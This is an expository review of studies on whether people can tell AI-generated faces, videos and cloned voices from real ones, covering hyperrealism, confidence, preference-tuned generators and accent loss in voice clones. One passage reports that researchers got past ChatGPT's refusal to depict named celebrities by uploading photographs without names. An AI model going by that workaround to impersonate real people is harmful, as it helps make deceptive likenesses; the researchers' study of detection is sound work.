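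Generated faces were rated as better proportioned than photographs, by 2.8 standard deviations on average. If the ratings follow bell curves, labeling every well-proportioned face as generated would sort roughly nine in ten faces correctly. People relied on proportion more than on any other cue, but they took good proportions as a sign that a face was human.

The comparison puts the human participants at a disadvantage, though, because the program learned from labelled examples, while participants never found out whether they were right. The program also used ratings averaged over 20 or more people, which smooths out individual quirks. Someone looking at a profile picture has only their own impression, and the best of the 124 participants reached only 80%. The 94% also applies to one generator and one set of 200 images, so it may not hold for others.

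### Confidence

Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On average they were about as sure of their answers on generated faces (64.8) as on photographs (64.6). But people who made more mistakes on generated faces tended to be more confident (correlation 0.385). On photographs, people who made more mistakes tended to be less confident (−0.235), as the researchers had expected.

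These two correlations may have a single cause. Someone who usually answers "real" will get most generated faces wrong and most photographs right. If confident people answer "real" more often, both correlations follow, and neither is evidence that confident people are worse at telling generated faces from photographs.

The researchers' other measure, meta-d′, is less vulnerable to this. It measures how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. It was negative for 59% of participants, meaning that they were surer when wrong than when right. People with low sensitivity also tended to have low meta-d′ (a correlation of 0.48), and 51% scored below zero on both. Miller and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who do badly at a task overestimate how well they are doing.

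A less damning explanation may be that people are surest about the faces that look most real to them, and here those were mostly generated. Anyone who mistakes signs of a generated face for signs of a real one will therefore be most confident when they are most wrong, even if they judge their own abilities as well as anyone else. Ivory and colleagues' results fit this explanation and suggest that confidence is a useful guide when people read the cues correctly. Their participants could tell Firefly faces from photographs reasonably well, and their confidence averaged 3.83 out of 5 when they were right and 3.51 when they were wrong.

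### Super-recognisers

If generated faces can be recognised by their averageness, people who are exceptionally good with faces might notice it. Dunn, White and colleagues (2026), in *Too good to be true*, compared 36 super-recognisers, people who score at the very top of standard face-recognition tests, with 89 motivated controls. According to Dolan (2026), in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, the controls had above-average but not exceptional skills, and everyone judged 200 White faces, half of them generated. The security company Bitdefender says the generator was StyleGAN2.

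Super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and controls 50.7%, a difference of about 13 faces out of 200. The effect size (d = 0.55) implies that a randomly chosen super-recogniser would outscore a randomly chosen control about 65% of the time, so the two groups' scores overlapped considerably.

On a balanced set, accuracy below 50% means that people judge generated faces real more often than photographs, and accuracy above 50% means the opposite. The controls scored 50.7%, so they showed no hyperrealism. Dunn and colleagues also found a 15-point gap between the super-recognisers and a more typical sample, which would put that sample at about 42%, almost the same as Miller and colleagues' participants. Generated faces that look more real than photographs to ordinary viewers may therefore look only as real to people who are somewhat better with faces and trying harder.

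The researchers measured averageness with neural networks trained to recognise people from their faces, rather than by asking for people's opinions. Such a network turns each face into a point in a space, and the generated faces clustered nearer the centre than the photographs. Super-recognisers were more likely to judge a face as generated if it lay closer to the centre. The controls showed no such pattern. Dolan reports that they relied instead on apparent age, often assuming that older-looking faces were real.

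Super-recognisers were more often right when they felt confident, but the controls' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. When the researchers combined the answers of eight super-recognisers, the group did better than its members alone, but combining the answers of eight controls gave no improvement. Averaging removes individual errors, so it helps only if the people in the group share some real information, and apparently the super-recognisers had some while the controls had almost none.

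Super-recognisers are normally far better than this at recognising real people. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) quotes one of the researchers, Amy Dawel, who thinks the best generated faces are given away "by what's too right". Most viewers don't seem to treat this as a warning sign.

### Older viewers

Miller and colleagues' participants were all 50 or younger. Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When fakes feel real*, extended the test to older people, analysing ratings from 61 adults aged 18 to 37 and 86 aged 60 to 89. Each person lay in a brain scanner and viewed 40 StyleGAN2 faces and 40 photographs. Each image appeared for three seconds, and the person then had three seconds to rate it on a scale from 100% likely to be fake to 100% likely to be real.

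On average, younger adults rated photographs about 52% likely to be real and generated faces 54%. Older adults also rated photographs about 52% likely to be real, but rated generated faces 63%. The researchers converted these answers to a scale from −5 to 5, on which younger adults averaged 0.18 for photographs and 0.43 for generated faces, and older adults averaged 0.17 and 1.28.

The effect was tiny in younger adults, though statistically reliable, and over four times as large in older ones. Washburn and colleagues suspect that older adults rely more on whether a face feels familiar, but they didn't ask participants how familiar the faces felt. Their explanation would fit the lens model, since familiarity was one of the cues that misled people. Older people may also have less experience of generated images, or find it harder to spot small flaws in three seconds. The older participants had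 nearly 17 years of education on average and were healthy enough for a scanner, so they may not be typical of their age group.

The researchers set ψ to 1 to avoid truncation, which moves generated faces towards the average, and replaced every background with plain grey. The effect still appeared, so it doesn't depend on truncation or scenery. But they also picked the faces by hand from a much larger pool and rejected those with obvious flaws. This could have brought back some of the typicality they had avoided, because generators are most likely to get unusual faces wrong.

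The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, a rough indicator of which brain regions are active. Washburn and colleagues focused on the anterior insula, which earlier research had linked to noticing important signals, including signs that a face is untrustworthy. In the 126 people with usable scans, this region was less active when people rated a face as more real, and less active for generated faces than for photographs. The researchers interpret this as a weaker warning signal.

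That is a reasonable interpretation, but the scans can't establish it. Researchers didn't manipulate the region's activity, so weak activity might be either a cause or a result of accepting a face. The anterior insula is also active in many situations, including plain uncertainty, so its activity alone doesn't show that someone is suspicious. And since people rated the generated faces as more real, the second result may largely repeat the first.

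The scans also don't explain why older people were more easily misled. The researchers had predicted a larger difference in the older group's anterior insula but found no significant age difference. They note that similar average activity doesn't prove the region works the same way at every age. In regions that process visual detail and faces, younger people's brains responded more strongly to generated faces than to photographs, and this difference was smaller in older people. That might be part of the answer, but it came from a supplementary whole-brain analysis.

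### Whether averageness makes a face look real

Miller and colleagues argue that generated faces are closer to the average than real ones, and that this makes them look real. The evidence for the first claim is good. Raters thought that generated faces stood out less, Dunn and colleagues' neural networks placed them nearer the centre, and Ivory and Nightingale found the same with facial landmarks, although the gap was smaller on that measure (about half a standard deviation, against 1.85 for the raters).

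The second part is more doubtful. Ivory and colleagues cite a study against it in which Ivory and Nightingale tested whether people were less accurate at judging more average faces. They divided the 1,200 faces whose averageness they had measured into 24 groups by source, gender and race, and found no significant link between averageness and accuracy in any group.

Averageness may still have had a small effect. In all eight groups of StyleGAN2 faces, accuracy fell slightly as averageness rose, as Miller and colleagues would predict. If the two were unrelated, all eight slopes would point that way less than 1% of the time. But the decline averaged only about three percentage points per standard deviation of averageness. StyleGAN2 faces were about half a standard deviation more average than photographs, so averageness of this kind would make people judge them human perhaps 1.5 points more often.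 The gap that Miller and colleagues found for White faces was 17 points in the old data and 15 in the new.

A face could also be average in ways that landmarks miss, and the raters' larger gap suggests that this happens. But broader measures don't support the idea either. In the lens model, the distinctiveness ratings had a weight of only 0.01. Dunn and colleagues' controls were no more likely to judge central faces real than distinctive ones, though they were the viewers one might expect averageness to mislead.

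Averageness might still work indirectly, through familiarity and memorability. Face-space theory predicts that average faces will feel familiar and be hard to remember, and these were two of the three cues that people misread. The lens model holds both cues constant, so it would make averageness look irrelevant even if it had this indirect effect. But the total effect of averageness should then show up when researchers look at it alone, and Ivory and Nightingale's small slopes make a large total effect unlikely.

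The best-supported part of the explanation, which is narrower than the original theory, is that StyleGAN2's White faces look better proportioned than photographs and most people treat good proportions as a sign of a real person. The reasons for this, and for the absence of the effect in other races, remain unclear. The evidence also consists only of correlations between ratings or measurements and judgements. Oosterhof and Todorov exaggerated the features of faces to see how trustworthiness changed, but nobody in these studies did the equivalent by evening out the proportions in photographs of real people and checking whether viewers then found them more real.

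## Whether the effect holds for newer image generators

Most of the evidence that people mistake generated faces for real ones comes from StyleGAN2, an image generator from 2020. People who want a fake portrait today are more likely to use ChatGPT or Adobe Firefly. Two recent experiments with those tools reached opposite results. People judged Firefly faces real far less often than photographs in one, but judged ChatGPT faces real far more often than photographs in the other.

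### Firefly faces and cloned voices

Ivory and colleagues used photographs from Nightingale and Farid's set and portraits that Alexis McGuire's team had generated for the 2026 replication with Adobe's Firefly, available since 2023. Participants accepted 74% of the photographs as real but only 43% of the Firefly faces, and only about one in eight participants did no better than guessing.

Firefly's faces showed the reverse of hyperrealism, yet the diffusion faces had the highest trustworthiness ratings in McGuire's replication. A generator can apparently produce faces that people trust more than photographs and also recognise as generated more often than not. But different people rated the faces and tried to detect the generated ones, so nobody knows whether the raters would still have trusted a face after recognising it as generated.

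The same participants were right about voices only 54% of the time, and more than a third did no better than guessing. Skill with faces barely predicted skill with voices, as sensitivity on one task accounted for 2% of the variation in sensitivity on the other.

People who felt sure about faces also felt sure about voices, and average confidence was almost the same on both tasks (3.74 and 3.79 out of 5), although the voices were much harder. To see whether confidence tracked correctness, the researchers used a score that amounts to the chance that a person felt surer of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 meaning no insight. Participants averaged 0.59 for faces and 0.48 for voices. Although the voice score was slightly below 0.5, average confidence in voices was slightly higher when participants were right (3.83) than when they were wrong (3.74), and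 both results are close to no insight.

Participants who said they relied on inflection, the rise and fall of speech, were more likely to judge voices real, but their judgments were no more accurate. Those who listened for breaths between words were slightly more accurate.

### ChatGPT's portraits

Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, started from 96 of Nightingale and Farid's photographs, balanced across gender and the same four racial groups. They uploaded each one to ChatGPT and asked for a picture of a fictional person with similar characteristics, with the same background and lighting. ChatGPT passed a description of the photograph to DALL·E, a diffusion model whose third version dates from 2023. The researchers then adjusted the colour, brightness, contrast and blur of each portrait to match its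 photograph.

The 110 participants each judged 96 faces with no time limit, never seeing both members of a pair. They were right 43% of the time, with a d′ of −0.50, almost exactly what Miller and colleagues had found for White StyleGAN2 faces. They also leaned strongly towards "real", with a response bias of −0.51. (Kramer and colleagues reverse the sign.)

The researchers fitted a statistical model to estimate how a typical participant would judge a typical face. They estimated that such a person would accept 62% of the photographs and 80% of the generated portraits as real. The plain averages show a slightly smaller gap. Participants judged 43% of all the images and 58% of the photographs correctly, which implies that they accepted about 72% of the generated portraits as real. Both sets of figures show hyperrealism, because generated portraits were accepted as real more often than photographs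 were.

### Celebrities

A convincing picture of a famous person is harder to generate, because viewers already know what that person looks like. Kramer and colleagues collected photographs of 100 celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors, and asked ChatGPT for a new picture of each in a different pose. It refused to depict celebrities by name, so they uploaded the photographs without names. They replaced the few celebrities it still refused to depict, including Tom Hanks.

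A second group of 115 people saw 100 pictures, half of them generated, each with the celebrity's name above it. They were right 52% of the time, no better than guessing. The model estimates that a typical participant accepted 70% of the photographs and 68% of the generated pictures.

Participants also rated how familiar they had been with each face, from 1 to 7, and familiarity improved accuracy only on the photographs. From the lowest to the highest rating, estimated accuracy rose from 59% to 79% on photographs but fell from 34% to 29% on generated pictures. Sensitivity (d′) rose from about −0.2 to about 0.25, while the bias towards answering "real" grew stronger. Kramer and colleagues suggest that people who know a face well have seen it in many lights, moods and haircuts, so they may accept a slightly wrong picture as the same person on another day.

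In the third experiment, the researchers placed two other photographs of the celebrity beside the picture in question and labelled them as real. Accuracy among 127 new participants rose to 58%, and d′ to 0.46. A typical participant now recognised 56% of the generated pictures instead of 32%, but participants also accepted fewer photographs as real (62% instead of 70%). Familiarity still made almost no difference to how often they recognised generated pictures (55% at the lowest rating and 57% at the highest).

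Online, the comparison pictures may not be real. In the last experiment, 120 people saw three unlabelled pictures of a celebrity and had to say which one was generated, or that all three were photographs. They were right 41% of the time. Kramer and colleagues compare this with the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four answers. But half of the sets contained no generated picture, so always answering "all real" would have scored 50%.

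The participants did better than random guessing. They found the generated picture in 33% of the sets that had one, and wrongly picked a photograph in half of the sets that had none. Someone who picked a picture at random in half of all sets would have found the generated one only 17% of the time. Familiarity helped modestly here, raising the model's estimated chance of finding it from 22% to 31%.

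### How much depends on the generator

A third experiment also used ChatGPT, and its participants did very well, which counts against the simplest explanation for the split, that ChatGPT makes more convincing faces than Firefly. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) took 70 photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ, the collection Nightingale and Farid also used. For each photograph, they had ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3 each write a prompt to recreate it, then generate a portrait from that prompt.

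The study used portraits made with ChatGPT and Imagen 3 in July 2025. By then ChatGPT had replaced DALL·E with GPT-4o's own image generation, introduced that March. Imagen 3 dates from 2024. The 1,664 participants were right 85.2% of the time. Most used phones, and those who did recognised 80% of ChatGPT's portraits and 88% of Imagen's as generated.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, calculated sensitivity from the same study's data. Young adults' sensitivity was about 2.4, nearly three times the 0.85 for Firefly faces, and response bias was close to zero at every age. The portraits weren't trivially easy to judge, since 19 AI models scored between 58.3% and 92.8% on them. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, beat people in their twenties, who averaged 88.5%.

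Generators are hard to compare across separate experiments because the experiments differ in other ways too. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* by testing five generators with the same procedure. They assigned each of 524 people to one generator and tested whether they could tell its faces from photographs in Flickr-Faces-HQ. Some questions showed a single face, and others showed a photograph and a generated face side by side. The table gives average accuracy before any training, combining the two training groups. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50% in both columns.

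| Generator | Type | Year | One face at a time | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | 2020 | 57% | 62% |
| StyleGAN3 | GAN | 2021 | 65% | 67% |
| GRAM-HD | GAN | 2023 | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Diffusion model | 2024 | 89% | 95% |
| GPT-5's image generator | Part of a multimodal chatbot | 2025 | 78% | 85% |

The share of generated faces that people accepted as real varied by more than 30 percentage points across the five generators, and faces from the oldest were the hardest to spot. None of the five produced hyperrealism, since people accepted photographs as real more often than faces from any generator.

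Guo and colleagues had earlier examined 100 images from each generator for visible flaws. The flaws in the GAN images tended to be small and local, such as mismatched earrings. GPT-5's images had few of these, but more than half of them looked too perfect and idealised overall, as did more than half of Stable Diffusion's. None of the GAN images did. Untrained viewers can notice that look at a glance, but few of them check small details like earrings.

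*What you see is not what you get anymore* summarises a much broader study that supports the same conclusion. In it, 50,444 people judged whether pictures of people, including full-length shots and groups, were photographs or had been generated by Midjourney, Stable Diffusion or Firefly. They correctly identified 76% of the generated pictures and 74% of the photographs.

Kramer and colleagues' result is therefore the exception among tests of newer generators, and DALL·E's technology is probably not the reason. None of these experiments used GPT-Image-2, which OpenAI released in 2026, and their most recent portraits are more than a year old.

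### Editing, race, time and examples

The editing is the most plausible reason for the exception. Kramer and colleagues wanted to compare faces rather than photographic styles, so they gave the generated portraits the colours, contrast and blur of ordinary snapshots. Those changes would have weakened the idealised look that seems to make images from newer generators recognisable as generated.

Blur also hides fine texture. In Kim and Kim's study, where the only alteration was a small white patch in the corner of every image, people on phones who said they used texture scored four points higher than those who didn't, after allowing for age and other strategies. Ivory and colleagues found that people who paid attention to skin smoothness tended to be more accurate. But Kramer and colleagues did not test the unedited versions, so the size of the editing's effect is unknown. Editing also better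 explains why the generated faces might look as real as photographs than why they looked more real.

Image selection can also matter. Guo and colleagues' participants were right 57% of the time on StyleGAN2 faces, compared with 48% in the 2022 experiment, for which Nightingale and Farid had discarded images with obvious flaws. Screening would produce a gap in this direction, though the two studies also differed in other ways. Edited and hand-picked portraits are arguably the more relevant test for fraud, since a fraudster can edit and select images in minutes.

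Ivory and colleagues suggest that hyperrealism needs faces of a familiar kind, which could explain why they didn't find it. Only 11 of their 40 faces were White, and 91 of their 172 participants were Black. Kramer and colleagues' results count against this as a full explanation. Three quarters of their participants were White, but only a quarter of the faces were. Even if participants had accepted every generated White face as real, they would still have had to accept about 63% of the other generated faces to reach the overall average, compared with 58% for photographs. Sulimani and colleagues used only White faces, yet participants recognised 65% of the generated ones and 65% of the photographs, leaning towards neither answer.

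Viewing time explains even less. Ivory and colleagues showed each face for 2.75 seconds. Kramer and colleagues set no time limit, and their participants did worse. Kim and Kim set no limit either, but their participants typically took about three seconds to judge a generated portrait.

Age probably accounts for a little of the 22-point gap between the two experiments (65% and 43%). Ivory and colleagues recruited only people under 31, while Kramer and colleagues' first group had an average age of 41. In Kim and colleagues' data, people in their twenties scored only eight points higher than people in their forties.

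The examples participants saw may also have shifted their answers. Ivory and colleagues began with four labelled photographs and four labelled Firefly faces, then gave feedback on practice questions. Kramer and colleagues gave no such examples, but warned that a few *obviously* generated images would appear as attention checks. Someone who expects generated faces to be obvious will tend to answer "real" to everything else, which fits the strong response bias. But a bias towards answering "real" can't push d′ below zero by itself, and Guo and colleagues' participants did well before they had seen any examples.

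The surrounding pictures may change how people see the photographs. Kramer and colleagues' participants judged 58% of their 96 photographs real, whereas the 2022 participants, who saw the same photographs mixed with StyleGAN2 faces, judged 51% real. When Ivory and colleagues showed photographs from the same set next to Firefly faces, participants judged 74% real. Similarly, good voice clones make genuine recordings sound less real. But the samples differed, and Ivory and colleagues used only 20 of the photographs.

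### Generated video

Recent tests of video have mostly used scenes rather than faces. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real and 18 generated clips of history, film and nature. The generators were Wan VACE and Google's Veo 3, both from 2025, and LTX Video, from 2024. Participants were right 60% of the time. They correctly identified 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those made from a written prompt. They took the other 57% of the prompted clips for real, compared with 64% of the real clips.

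A much larger study, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), had three reviewers judge each of nearly 18,000 videos as real, generated or uncertain. They called 71.9% of the real videos real. They had the most trouble with Seedance 2.0, released in early 2026, and Kling, recognising their clips as generated 40.7% and 45.1% of the time. They called at most 59% of Seedance's clips and 48% of Kling's real, so even the most convincing generated videos were judged real less often than real ones.

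How well people do on these tests also depends partly on which clips the researchers choose. For *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), researchers made clips with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, kept the realistic ones, and tested 58 generated and real clips on 100 people before choosing 42 for the main experiment. Results for floods and forests may not carry over to a person talking to the camera, where viewers can also check the voice and lip movements.

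### Tuning generators on what people like

One possible reason that people like faces from newer generators so much, even if those faces are often easier to recognise as generated, is that developers now train many of these generators on people's preferences. People compare pictures and choose the ones they prefer, and a separate network, called a reward model, learns to predict those choices and score any picture. The developers then adjust the generator so that its pictures score higher. A face can score highly for being pleasant to look at, whether or not it looks like a photograph of a real person.

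In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were generated, though half were photographs of celebrities. Between the two photographs in a set, participants tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness only after ranking the faces, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their rankings.

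The researchers altered 40 features one at a time in 100 portraits and scored the results with five reward models trained on such preferences. In four of the models, scores correlated more strongly with attractiveness (0.49 to 0.68) than with any other feature. Because the editing software might have improved the pictures in other ways, the researchers also tested one model on unaltered photographs. Its scores still correlated with attractiveness, but more weakly (0.35).

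Finally, the researchers tuned two older generators, one of them Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 2022, to score higher with reward models. As the tuning went on, the faces became younger and more female, and a program trained to estimate attractiveness gave them higher scores. Optimising for reward can also override instructions. When the researchers asked another generator, PixArt-α, for "a photo of an unattractive face", its pictures averaged 0.15 for attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. After they optimised the pictures for a reward model's score, the average was 0.87.

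Mannering and colleagues count 10 preference-tuned models among the 18 on a leading ranking of open-weight image generators in August 2026. Three were untuned, and the documentation for the other five didn't make clear whether they were tuned. The count excludes closed systems such as Firefly and ChatGPT. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, one of the three untuned models, had the idealised look more than half the time in Guo and colleagues' sample, so preference tuning can't be the only source of that look. Attractive training pictures could also produce it.

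The link to trust is also indirect. Mannering and colleagues' participants tended to give higher ranks to faces they found trustworthy, but the evidence for this was weaker than for attractiveness, and the researchers didn't measure trustworthiness after tuning. The hiring experiment suggests that a large rise in attractiveness may bring only a small rise in trust.

It is even less clear whether tuning makes faces look more real. Mannering and colleagues describe an experiment by Dominique Makowski and others in which people were more likely to judge attractive faces real, but every face was a photograph shown briefly. In the earlier experiments that mixed photographs with GAN faces, people were less likely to judge attractive faces real.

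## Cloned voices compared with the speakers they copy

Researchers can compare a voice clone with the speaker it copies, but they compare most generated faces with photographs of unrelated people because those faces show nobody in particular. Two studies that compared clones with the original speakers seem to disagree. Lavan and colleagues found that clones sounded as real as genuine voices, but not more real. Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer*, found that listeners rated clones as more humanlike, warmer and more trustworthy than the speakers themselves.

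### Clones that pass as human

Lavan and colleagues took recordings of 40 people aged 18 to 33, nearly all British or American, from a research database. Each voice read one sentence. In one experiment, 50 listeners in Britain heard these recordings mixed with 40 generic generated voices of the same genders and accents. In another, 50 different listeners heard them mixed with clones of the 40 speakers.

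Listeners judged 81% of the genuine voices and 41% of the generic ones human, for a d′ of 1.30. When genuine voices were mixed with clones, listeners judged 62% of the genuine voices and 58% of the clones human, for a d′ of 0.10, which is too close to zero to rule out chance. The same listeners also rated how real each voice sounded from 0 to 100, and clones averaged 56.6 and genuine voices 57.6.

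Some clones sounded more real than the speakers they copied, while others sounded much less real. But each score is based on one short clip, and if clones and speakers were equally convincing, about half of the clones would score higher by chance. Lavan and colleagues suggest that voices may be harder to make hyperrealistic than faces. A recording unfolds over time, which gives listeners more chances to notice something wrong.

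In one experiment, generic voices averaged 57.9 out of 100 for trustworthiness and genuine voices 53.8, a gap too large to put down to chance. In the other, clones averaged 58.9 and genuine voices 57.1, a gap that chance could explain. These results don't show that people trust generic voices more than clones. The clones' average was a point higher, and the generic voices had a bigger lead mainly because the genuine recordings scored about three points lower in that experiment. The difference between the two leads, 4.2 and 1.9 points, could also be due to chance.

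A voice can apparently sound less real than a genuine one and still earn slightly higher trustworthiness ratings. The researchers had expected the opposite, because people in earlier studies had liked artificial voices less. Listeners also rated both kinds of generated voice as more dominant than genuine ones, by nearly 18 points for generic voices (58.1 against 40.4) and about 5 for clones (49.4 against 44.0).

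### How the surrounding voices change the answers

Both experiments used the same 40 genuine recordings, but listeners judged 81% of them human when the generated voices were generic and 62% when they were clones. Lavan and colleagues think that unconvincing generic voices make genuine ones stand out as human, whereas good clones make listeners doubt their judgment.

To put every voice in the same context, they played all 120 voices to 50 new listeners. The genuine voices now scored 72%, between the two earlier figures. The clones rose from 58% to 70%, and the generic voices stayed at about the same level (39%). The clones' d′ was 0.13. (The published d′ for generic voices in this experiment, 2.93, must be an error, since 72% and 39% imply a value of about 0.9.)

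Across all voices, listeners answered "human" 61% of the time in the first experiment, 60% in the second and 60% in the third, although only a third of the voices in the last one were genuine. They seem to have given a roughly fixed share of "human" answers to whichever voices sounded most human. Genuine recordings got most of those answers when the other voices were generic, but split them almost evenly with the clones when the other voices were cloned.

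The same arithmetic fits some of the face experiments. People accepted far more of the photographs as real in Ivory and colleagues' experiment than in Miller and colleagues', yet in both they judged between 58% and 59% of all the faces real. The share was higher in Kramer and colleagues' experiment, at 65%, but the match between the other two suggests that people adjust their threshold to the set of faces they are shown.

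In any study that uses a fixed mixture of items, the share of genuine voices that people accept depends partly on what else they hear, so the 62% figure doesn't mean that people doubt four in ten of the genuine voices they meet in daily life. The share of clones that fool people is just as unstable, and rose from 58% to 70%. Comparisons within one set are more dependable, because listeners apply the same threshold to both kinds of voice. The gap between clones and genuine voices was small in both experiments (four points, then two), so the finding of no hyperrealism holds up.

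Outside the laboratory, generated voices make up a smaller share of what people hear than the half or two thirds used in experiments, and nobody asks listeners to tell them from real ones. Lavan and colleagues suggest that studies of deception should include generated voices about as often as people encounter them in daily life.

They collected their data in October 2024, and some newer results go further. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people listened to 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and did worse than chance at telling generated voices from genuine ones. If half of the excerpts were generated, that is hyperrealism, though with only 16 excerpts, a few odd recordings could have a large effect.

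In *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors* (Diel, Bäuerle and colleagues, 2025), 93 people in Germany rated recordings of mindfulness exercises. They rated two stock voices from ElevenLabs as slightly more humanlike than a professional actress reading the same texts, by about a third of a standard deviation. Because the study used only one actress, the result may reflect her delivery as much as the quality of generated voices.

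### Clones that listeners rated above the speaker

Zhou and colleagues recorded 86 people in the United States who spoke English as a non-native language. The speakers had 22 language backgrounds and described their own accents as anything from none to very strong. Each read a nine-sentence passage about a grandfather. The researchers cloned every voice with ElevenLabs V3 and two open-source models, Coqui-XTTS and Chatterbox. Each system received a recording of one sentence and generated the next sentence in the cloned voice, so it never had the recording that listeners would compare with the clone.

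The 177 listeners lived in the United States and spoke only English. In each session, a listener rated 20 shuffled clips, ten from real speakers and ten from their clones, on five-point scales. Each session used one cloning system and speakers of one sex, so that differences between systems or between men's and women's voices wouldn't affect the comparison. The researchers collected 4,000 annotations in total.

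The clones averaged 2.8 for warmth, compared with 2.4 for the speakers. Listeners also rated the clones as more authoritative, more humanlike and more like a "customer service voice". Listeners were more willing to trust instructions or answers from the clones and more comfortable with the idea of an intimate conversation with them. The differences held for each of the three systems, and for men's and women's voices separately.

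The warmth gap is a tenth of the scale's range, whereas Lavan and colleagues' clones gained about a fiftieth of their scale's range in trustworthiness. The comparison is rough because warmth and trustworthiness aren't the same. For the questions about trust and intimacy, listeners reported what they thought they would do, but they didn't have to follow any instructions or confide anything.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the changes came from giving the systems too little speech to copy or from default settings that added expression. The same changes appeared when they used longer samples, averaging 37 seconds, and when they turned down ElevenLabs' expressiveness setting.

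### Accents and individual character

Zhou and colleagues argue that cloning moves voices towards a particular way of speaking. Listeners thought the clones sounded much more like native English speakers than the people they copied did. Software that sorts speech into 16 English accents classified many clones as American, British, Canadian, Australian or New Zealand English when it had given the original speakers other accents. It put every Coqui-XTTS clone into one of these five groups. The clones also varied less than the speakers did in how long they took to read the sentences.

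The researchers then tested whether cloning made speakers harder to tell apart. They took the 43 speakers who had nine usable sentences, trained a random forest on five sentences from each, and had it identify the speaker of the other four. The model used 30 measurements, such as loudness and how sound energy was spread across frequencies. It identified the speaker correctly 85% of the time for genuine recordings and 53% of the time for clones, compared with about 2% for guessing. With clones, it also misclassified women as men more often (17.2% of the time, compared with 7.4% for genuine recordings) and men as women more often (9.3%, compared with 2.9%).

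That is a large drop, but it may not be entirely due to cloning making the speakers sound more alike. The speakers recorded themselves, so the sound of each person's microphone and room would help a program identify their genuine voice, and a clone may lose some of that sound. Each cloned sentence was also based on a different reference clip, so one person's clones may have varied more from sentence to sentence than the person did. That would make identification harder even if the speakers were no more alike on average.

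The researchers also used Chatterbox to clone the voices for 50 rounds, each time copying the previous clone. The voices drifted in a shared direction and rose in pitch, whereas random errors alone should have scattered them around their starting points. They also moved closer together, although the distance from the centre of the group to the farthest speaker shrank by only about 8% (from 366 to 336). The shared drift is the stronger evidence that cloning changes voices systematically.

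Human listeners also match a clone to its speaker less often than they match two genuine recordings of that speaker. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 people whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker, using the voices of 100 public figures with several kinds of American accent. Listeners answered "same" 69% of the time for two genuine recordings of one person, 59% for a genuine recording and a clone, and 26% for genuine recordings of two people of the same gender with similar accents and ages. The rate for clones was about three quarters of the way from the rate for similar strangers to the rate for the same person.

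Tang and Groh's results give less support to the idea that clones all sound alike. Listeners matched a genuine voice with another person's clone only 27% of the time, about the same rate as with that other person's genuine recording. If clones all sounded alike, a clone of one person should often pass for someone else in the group. These clones seem to have lost some of the speaker's identity without taking on anyone else's. However, the speakers all had American accents, which a commercial system has probably learned well, and all the clones in the main test came from one company, Cartesia.

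Clones can also reproduce native speakers' regional accents poorly. Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, used two systems to clone two Scottish and two Australian speakers. They asked people from the same region as each speaker to rate how closely the clone's accent matched the original, with higher scores for closer matches. The Scottish clones averaged about 2.3 and the Australian clones 3.0.

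When the researchers rebuilt the Scots' recordings with software meant to preserve the way a person articulates, the same Scottish listeners gave scores of 3.9 and 3.6, so they weren't simply harsh judges. Four speakers are too few to show that Scottish accents in general fare worse, but the result shows that cloning can lose accents that aren't foreign.

Cloning can remove signs of illness. In the Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026), Pasquale Bottalico and colleagues cloned six healthy voices and six with dysphonia, which makes a voice rough, strained or breathy. Listeners found the clones of dysphonic voices easier to detect than clones of healthy voices, apparently because the system had removed much of the roughness.

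### Why the two studies differ

The two experiments differed in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Lavan and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 40 people, nearly all with British or American accents | 86 non-native speakers of English |
| Genuine recordings | Database clips, with noise, breaths and clicks removed | The speakers' own recordings, trimmed and set to equal loudness |
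| Cloning systems | ElevenLabs (2024) | ElevenLabs V3, Coqui-XTTS, Chatterbox |
| Speech behind each clone | About four minutes | One sentence, about five seconds |
| Listeners | 50 per experiment, in Britain | 177, in the United States |
| Main question | Human or generated? | How humanlike, warm, authoritative and so on? |

The results most likely differ because the studies used different speakers. Lavan and colleagues could use only accents that ElevenLabs offered for its generic voices, and they limited the British speakers to people from the South-East or with a standard southern accent. Nearly all their speakers therefore already spoke in a way that the software handles well. If cloning pulls voices towards a norm, it would have changed these voices less than those of many of Zhou and colleagues' speakers.

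The wording of the question probably widened the gap. Zhou and colleagues asked "Does the clip sound humanlike?" and deliberately left the question ambiguous. They suspect that listeners' idea of a humanlike voice includes fluency and standard English, so someone could rate a halting reader low without doubting that the reader was a person. Lavan and colleagues asked listeners whether each voice came from a human or an AI model, and a foreign accent is no reason to answer "AI".

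An experiment on native speakers supports this reading. Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Human Voice in AI*, cloned two British speakers and one American from recordings of children's stories. Listeners rated the clones from one system, XTTS-v2, as clearly less natural than the real recordings. Zhou and colleagues' listeners, however, had rated clones from a Coqui model in the same family as more humanlike than the speakers.

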